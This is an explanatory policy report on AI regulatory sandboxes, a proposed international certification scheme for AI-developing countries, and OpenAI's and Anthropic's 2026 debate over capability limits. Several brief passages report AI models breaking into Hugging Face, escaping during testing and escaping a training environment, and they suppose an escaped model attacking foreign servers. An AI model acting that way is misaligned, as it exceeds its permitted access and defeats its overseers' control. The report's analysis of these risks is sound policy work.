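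The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the pilot agreement only after the fact. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), noting that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The pilot continued, and the office now discusses medical proposals with a working group of the board before approving them.

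Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law also does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. It adds that the Food and Drug Administration, the federal medicines regulator, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A new administration could change that position without Utah's agreement.

At least seven companies have signed agreements since December 2024. Besides ElizaChat and Doctronic, they include Dentacor, which helps dentists with diagnosis, and two more prescription services, Legion Health and August AI. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that in October the state added pilots for acne care and postpartum physical therapy. These newer pilots carry more risk because the AI assesses a patient's condition and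 recommends a treatment that no doctor has yet prescribed.

### Schemes in Europe, Texas, London and Washington

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The July 2026 amendments moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Many governments were not ready; Forkast reports that in June only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that will supervise the Act. The law firm CMS says the EU's AI Office can now also run its own sandbox.

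The European design is closer to the FCA's than to Utah's. The authority supervises the test and advises the company on how to comply. The company remains liable for harm to others, but it is exempt from the Act's fines if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

Under the original timetable, the sandboxes and the duties on high-risk systems such as hiring software were due on the same day, so a company might have had no chance to test its product before the duties applied. With the postponement, the last sandboxes should open four months before those duties begin, which is still too short for a six-month test like the FCA's.

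Texas law has allowed a sandbox since January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* lets an approved participant test an AI system for a limited time without a state licence or registration. The law firm Ogletree Deakins says the limit is 36 months and describes the application and quarterly reports as a real burden. A state council is supposed to advise on the programme, but GovTech reported in 2026 that its members had not been appointed yet. No private participants are publicly known.

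Britain wants to extend the idea beyond finance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) proposed a sandbox for AI products that existing rules hold back, in any industry. RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab* describes two options: one sandbox run by the government, or several run by regulators. Ministers could make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation, which gets less scrutiny in Parliament than a full act, according to the law firm Wiggin. In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government intended to legislate (Hansard, 2026), but a written answer in June still used conditional language, describing what the lab "would be" (UK Parliament, 2026).

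Senator Ted Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* in the U.S. Senate in 2025. It would let companies ask for relief from federal rules. A waiver would last up to two years, and a company could renew it for a total of ten, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. The company would have to tell the public that it was in the sandbox and report any harm within 72 hours. Legisletter's *S. 2750* shows no progress since the Senate sent the bill to committee in September 2025.

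| Scheme | What it relaxes | Time limit | Participants | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, Britain | Little; mainly gives advice and easier authorisation | Six months | 118 accepted by July 2019 | More capital raised; effect on consumers unmeasured |
| Utah | State rules named in each agreement | 12 months, with up to two extensions | At least seven companies | Early safety reports; no robust evidence of benefits |
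| EU national sandboxes | Fines under the AI Act | Depends on the test plan | No EU-wide count | None for the EU as a whole |
| Texas | State licences and registration | 36 months | None known | None |
| AI Growth Lab, Britain | Rules still to be chosen | Undecided | None; not open | None |
| SANDBOX Act, United States | Federal rules | Two years, renewable up to ten | None; not law | None |

### Whether places will compete by waiving protections

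Sandboxes could encourage jurisdiction shopping. A company might look for the state with the longest waiver and the least scrutiny, and other states might then loosen their terms to win it back. Texas already allows a test three times as long as Utah's initial waiver.

A state can excuse a company only from that state's rules, which is the main limit on this competition. Doctronic cannot use its Utah agreement to renew prescriptions in Nevada, and moving its headquarters to Salt Lake City would not help, because eligibility depends on having customers in Utah. The people who bear the risk therefore live in the state that accepted it, and they can complain to their officials and vote. This gives Utah more reason for caution than if it waived a duty on developing AI, since it would then gain the offices while much of the danger fell on people elsewhere. The Texas programme is more exposed to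 that problem because, according to Ogletree Deakins, it covers research and training as well as testing.

In the EU, a company that finishes a test in one country can sell in all 27 member states. A lenient national authority could therefore attract companies from across the union. The Act's duties still apply after the test, which limits what the company gains. But officials who have coached a company for months may find it harder to judge its product strictly. In the near term, start-ups may choose a country simply because its sandbox is open.

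Competition can also weaken supervision from inside the supervising office. Utah's office has to both protect the public and foster innovation, and a new pilot is visible evidence that it is fostering innovation. The medical board's complaint shows how such an office can leave out the people most likely to object. Utah's requirement that the industry's regulator sign every agreement offers some protection, as does publishing the agreements.

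The SANDBOX Act would weaken that kind of check. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*, points out that a waiver would take effect automatically if an agency did not act within 90 days. The White House science office could also overrule an agency that refused. An understaffed agency would end up granting nationwide waivers it had never examined. In announcing the bill, Cruz said that a sandbox "is not a free pass" because companies would still have to obey the law. However, they would not have to obey the rules that a waiver lifts, so the public's protection in those areas depends on how carefully officials check each application. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, places the bill in a broader movement to remove constraints on AI.

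More than 50 countries have copied the FCA's sandbox, which suggests that governments watch each other. Copying it does not show that they lowered their protections, since the British original kept most protections in place. Nobody appears to have measured whether any AI company has moved to join a sandbox.

### Whether a sandbox could hold a frontier model

A prescription service suits a sandbox because officials can limit the harm from mistakes. They know who the patients are and which medicines are involved, and a doctor can often correct a wrong renewal. A hiring program is harder to test fairly because the applicants, unlike the employer, may have little choice about taking part, and a bias against one group may show up only after hundreds of decisions. A regulator could still require the company to compare results between groups before selling the program widely.

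Limiting the number of customers does much less to contain a frontier model. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no customers, because the company was still testing them internally. A thief could copy a model's weights during a sandbox test, and ending the test would not remove the thief's copy. Insurance could not make up for a disaster that killed thousands of people.

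A test without incident would also reveal very little about the risk of rare disasters. By the same rule of thumb as before, a regulator would need about 30,000 uneventful releases to rule out a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per release. Under Utah's policy, the state's office is less willing to test a product when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which would seem to exclude the training of a frontier model.

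There is also little for a sandbox to waive. Utah had to relax a rule before Doctronic could operate, but California's SB 53 does not require permission to train or release a model. Waiving the law's disclosure duties would deprive the state of information, when one purpose of a sandbox is to collect it.

Supporters can fairly reply that other features of a sandbox would be useful for frontier models. A developer could release a model to a few known users, let officials examine the results and expand access only when the model meets agreed standards. Anthropic has already taken the first step by giving Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than the public Fable 5, only to selected organisations. Gradual release could reduce misuse by customers, but dangers inside the laboratory would still need security and testing rules that apply before the first customer gets access.

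The SANDBOX Act could blur this distinction. Public Citizen reads it as covering any federal regulation that affects an AI product. If Congress passed both this act and the FRONTIER Act, a developer might apply for a waiver from the minimum requirements for its safety framework. Congress could prevent this by excluding rules on catastrophic risk from the sandbox.

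## Certifying countries instead of firms: a proposed international minimum

When a country relaxes its AI rules to attract developers, people in other countries bear part of the risk. Their governments can regulate what is bought at home, but they have little say over what happens inside a foreign laboratory. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international body that would check governments instead of companies. Members would refuse AI products from countries that failed the check and could stop selling those countries advanced chips. No such body exists three years later, but governments already police ships, banks and company profits in similar ways.

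### Standard, audit, certificate, sanction

The proposal covers civilian AI, meaning all AI except what a state builds for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Twelve researchers wrote it, two of them from Microsoft. They call the new body the International AI Organization.

Governments would first have to agree on a minimum standard. The paper sketches one that requires each country to issue three kinds of licence.

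| What needs a licence | Suggested threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Each frontier model | More than 10^24 training operations | Tell the regulator before training; have the risks evaluated; control access and copying |
| Each AI company | An amount of training computation, with no figure given | Secure systems and a good record of compliance |
| Each large data centre | More than 1,000 advanced chips | Refuse unlicensed companies and projects; account for all chips bought; report customers who train frontier models |

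The figures were only examples. The model threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's, and the data-centre threshold is close to the figure of about 760 H100 chips in the American rule of November 2026.

The organisation would then audit each country, checking whether it had written the standard into law and could enforce it. National regulators would still inspect the companies, mainly because international inspectors might pass a developer's technical secrets to its rivals. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

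A country that passed would get a certificate covering its whole AI industry. A careful company in a country that failed would lose its markets because of its government's shortcomings, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for better enforcement at home.

Members would impose the sanctions through their own trade laws. They would ban products if AI from an uncertified country was used anywhere in the supply chain. On a strict reading, a German carmaker could not export a car to another member if its engineers had designed the brakes with an uncertified model. Members could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that most international treaties had failed to achieve their aims, and that those enforced through trade or finance did best.

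Sanctions usually suffer from free riding, because each country would like the others to bear the cost of punishing an offender. Under the paper's proposal, enforcement is a condition of the certificate, so a member that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk losing its own access to the other members' markets. This version is vulnerable to the exit of a very large market, because other members might follow to keep trading with it.

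### Why moving would stop paying

In the earlier example, a developer paid $120 million to move abroad and avoid $200 million of testing. Under this scheme, a developer that moved to another certified country would face the same tests. If it moved to an uncertified one, it would avoid the tests but lose its customers in every member country and have trouble buying chips.

A sales rule like the EU's already does much of this for a large market. Certification would help small countries more. Suppose a developer earns $150 million in each of ten small countries, and each requires its own tests costing $200 million. The developer leaves all ten. If all ten accept the same tests, the developer spends $200 million to keep $1.5 billion in sales, so it stays.

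Certification would also cover models that nobody sells. The European Commission may have no power over the OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped during testing, because the AI Act excludes most work before release. Under the proposed standard, the developer's home country would have to license such a model before training began, and other members could hold that country to account if it did not. If a company such as DeepSeek told a foreign regulator that the country's law did not apply to it, the regulator could complain to the organisation that certifies the company's government.

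Trade treaties probably allow such bans. The paper's appendix cites their exceptions for protecting life and health and for essential security interests. A country cannot use these exceptions as a cover for protecting its own industry, but an agreed international standard would make it harder to sustain an accusation that it had done so.

### Ships under lax flags

A ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and many owners register their ships in countries where they do little business, which is a very old form of jurisdiction shopping. Ports respond by inspecting foreign ships and detaining unsafe ones until the owner repairs them. European maritime authorities have coordinated these inspections since 1982 and inspect ships more often if the flag has a poor record. The International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, audits the flag countries but leaves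 enforcement to the ports.

A hypothetical example shows why inspectors focus on ships with lax flags. Suppose a lax flag saves an owner $100,000 a year. Inspections lead to detention 10% of the time for lax-flag ships and 2% for strict-flag ships, and each detention costs the owner $200,000. With three inspections a year, the lax flag adds $48,000 in expected detention costs, so the owner still saves money. If inspectors visit lax-flag ships eight times a year and strict-flag ships three times, the added cost rises to $148,000, and the strict flag becomes cheaper.

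A ship has to dock somewhere, and an inspector can then board it and look at the engine. AI has no direct equivalent of a port, because a foreign model reaches its users as text over the internet. A regulator can test the model, but its answers reveal little about how the developer trained it or how well the developer guards the weights. The closest equivalent to a port is a data centre, which helps only if the model runs in a member country.

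Aviation works in much the same way. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country does not meet international safety standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards, so rival powers can evidently share a safety rule. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved greatly over that period, so the international rules explain only part of the decline.

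### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up, judges how well countries combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It assesses their laws against 40 recommendations and their results against 11 intended outcomes. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list", and the worst go on a "black list". Malta, an EU member, was on the grey list for a year from June 2021.

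The grey list works largely by making private banks and investors more cautious about a listed country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, used machine learning to estimate the damage. The Maltese site BusinessNow.mt reports its main result, an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP. The paper's estimates for direct, portfolio and other investment are 3%, 2.9% and 3.6%, which add up to 9.5%, so the breakdown is only approximate.

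The size of the effect is disputed. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, finds that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. That is a sixth to a third of the IMF paper's figure, if both measure flows and GDP over the same period, but even 1.3% is a serious loss for a country. The study tries to isolate the effect of the listing itself, and notes that firms may already adjust while the FATF is still evaluating a country. The whole process could therefore reduce inflows by more than the study's estimates.

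The pressure seems to change laws. According to Trager and colleagues, the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They add that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. An AI organisation could have the same problem. Countries might pass the model law and hire a regulator while their laboratories changed little.

The AI industry also has no close equivalent to banks. Almost every international payment passes through a bank that fears losing its access to dollars or euros, so a warning about a country spreads quickly. Cloud companies and app stores could play a similar role for AI services, but people can copy model weights between computers without using either.

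### The 15% minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for groups of companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose such a group makes a profit of 100 in its home country, where the tax rate is 5%. The home country collects 5, and under the agreement other countries where the group operates can collect the missing 10, so the group pays 15 in total (ignoring an allowance for staff and buildings). The home country could therefore raise its rate to 15% and collect the full 15 itself, since the low rate no longer attracts such groups.

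The minimum tax reduces the incentive to move but does not remove it. A company that moved from a country with a 25% rate to the low-tax country used to save 20 on this profit, and now it saves 10. A minimum safety standard would have the same limit, because developers could still move from a strict member country to one that did only what the certificate required.

The tax has a great advantage over AI rules because the countries enforcing it earn money. A country that bans an uncertified model loses a product its citizens wanted. Importing countries could "top up" safety by running the missing tests themselves and charging the developer for them. That would work for a model the developer wants to sell there, but not for one that stays in the laboratory. And although a late payment settles a tax bill, a late test cannot undo a theft of model weights.

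Tax officials also start from audited accounts, while AI regulators have no accepted measure of how safe a model is. And a powerful country can win exemptions for its companies. In June 2025, after the US Congress had considered a retaliatory tax, the G7 agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main minimum-tax rules that let other countries collect the difference.

### Which rules need an international agreement

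Agreements take years of diplomacy, so governments should save them for the rules that need them. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) offer a way to choose in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from Oxford that counts Trager among its authors. They examine nine areas of policy on data, computing and models, and give four reasons for acting internationally:

- The harm crosses borders.
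- Companies can escape a national rule through regulatory arbitrage.
- Some countries lack the ability to govern the problem alone.
- Rules or technical systems have to work together across countries.

The paper finds strong benefits in international oversight of computing providers. All four reasons apply to them: a developer can rent chips in another country within days, the resulting model can cause harm anywhere, few governments know how to supervise a data centre, and regulators can detect a developer that splits its work between countries only if they keep compatible records.

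By the same criteria, Utah's agreement on AI prescription renewals needs no treaty, since a mistake there wouldn't harm people in other countries. Rules on hiring software are a harder case. The harm is mostly local, but a small country may struggle to test the software, and a company that sells in thirty countries would save money if one test counted in all of them. Those are good reasons to share testing methods, but they hardly justify a trade ban.

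The duty to report serious incidents meets the criteria better than most other duties in laws like California's SB 53. A model that escapes its developer's control in a San Francisco laboratory can attack a server in Paris, and the regulator there needs a report it can use. Governments could agree on a common report without first settling how strict to be, so this would be a much easier starting point than a full licensing system.

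### Great powers, slow standards and downloadable models

The United States and China might both refuse to join. Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. In the nuclear case, all of them wanted to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. They hoped governments would begin at the summit held in Britain in November 2023, but it did not lead to a certification body.

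Without the United States, the scheme would be nearly useless. Most frontier developers are American, and the United States controls the best chips. European members would have to ban the models their own companies depend on, and few would do it. If the United States joined and China stayed out, members could still restrict China's access to chips and deny its developers some customers, but those developers would have a large market at home.

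The standard could also be out of date before the last country adopted it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) draws on the history of international bodies to warn that a central one may be slow and brittle. For example, if a developer finds a method that needs only a tenth of the computation, the 10^24 compute threshold must fall to 10^23 to cover equally capable models. But the developer and its government may not want to explain why, because that would tell rivals the method exists. The paper suggests that a government could recommend the change without giving its reasons, but says other governments would find this less convincing.

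Large developers might capture the organisation, because a few companies hold much of the knowledge needed to write the standard. A rule they helped to write could be easy for them to meet but hard for newcomers. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic groups to limit this kind of influence. An AI body could copy the arrangement, perhaps with safety groups in place of environmental ones, but those groups would still need access to technical information that the companies keep secret.

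Models with downloadable weights are the most practical difficulty. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long these models take to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. So if China stayed outside, even if a member banned every Chinese AI product, its residents could still download a model about as good as the best closed one from three or four months earlier.

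Those figures describe general ability, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter. The figures also depend on which countries have joined. Ergo is American and Kimi is Chinese, so if both countries were members, the standard would apply to both developers, and their regulators could require tests before the weights became public. With China outside, the scheme gives members a few months to prepare. Software companies could use that time to fix the flaws that a new model can find, but it is much too short to develop defences against threats such as an engineered disease.

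### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They present these limits on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a way to preserve human control, but insist that work on smarter AI should continue. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

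Their argument for shared rules applies the familiar worry about arbitrage to companies instead of countries. If one laboratory stops and the others do not, it falls behind. In September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". Altman also asked the UN Security Council for shared standards that month. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed the line.

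Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts three words in a row, giving the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. Guessing among four equally likely words would give the same perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is 2 bits. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

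OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for perplexity a week earlier and published the company's own scores. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate to be one of several measures. He quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who prefers it to computation alone because much of the progress in AI comes from using computation more efficiently. A limit on perplexity would still apply to a model trained by a method that needed a tenth of the computation, so a regulator could keep the threshold up to date without learning the method.

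Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan wants above all to prevent AI systems from improving themselves repeatedly without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks that, as the basis for a limit, it has drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

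A developer could therefore evade a limit based on loss alone by stopping the first stage just short of the limit and using the computation it saved on the second. The resulting model would comply with the limit but might be more dangerous than one that didn't.

Most of this disagreement is about the measure, and a combination of measures might settle it. Enforcement, the problem that Trager and colleagues tried to solve in 2023, is harder. OpenAI has proposed a standard without an auditor or a penalty, so a developer that ignored it would gain the lead that the others gave up. A national regulator could check compliance, but it would need to run the test itself on the raw model, since a developer trying to stay under the limit would have a reason to underreport its score. Developers will not welcome such testing; Pachocki wrote that even publishing the scores shows competitors more clearly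 where OpenAI stands.
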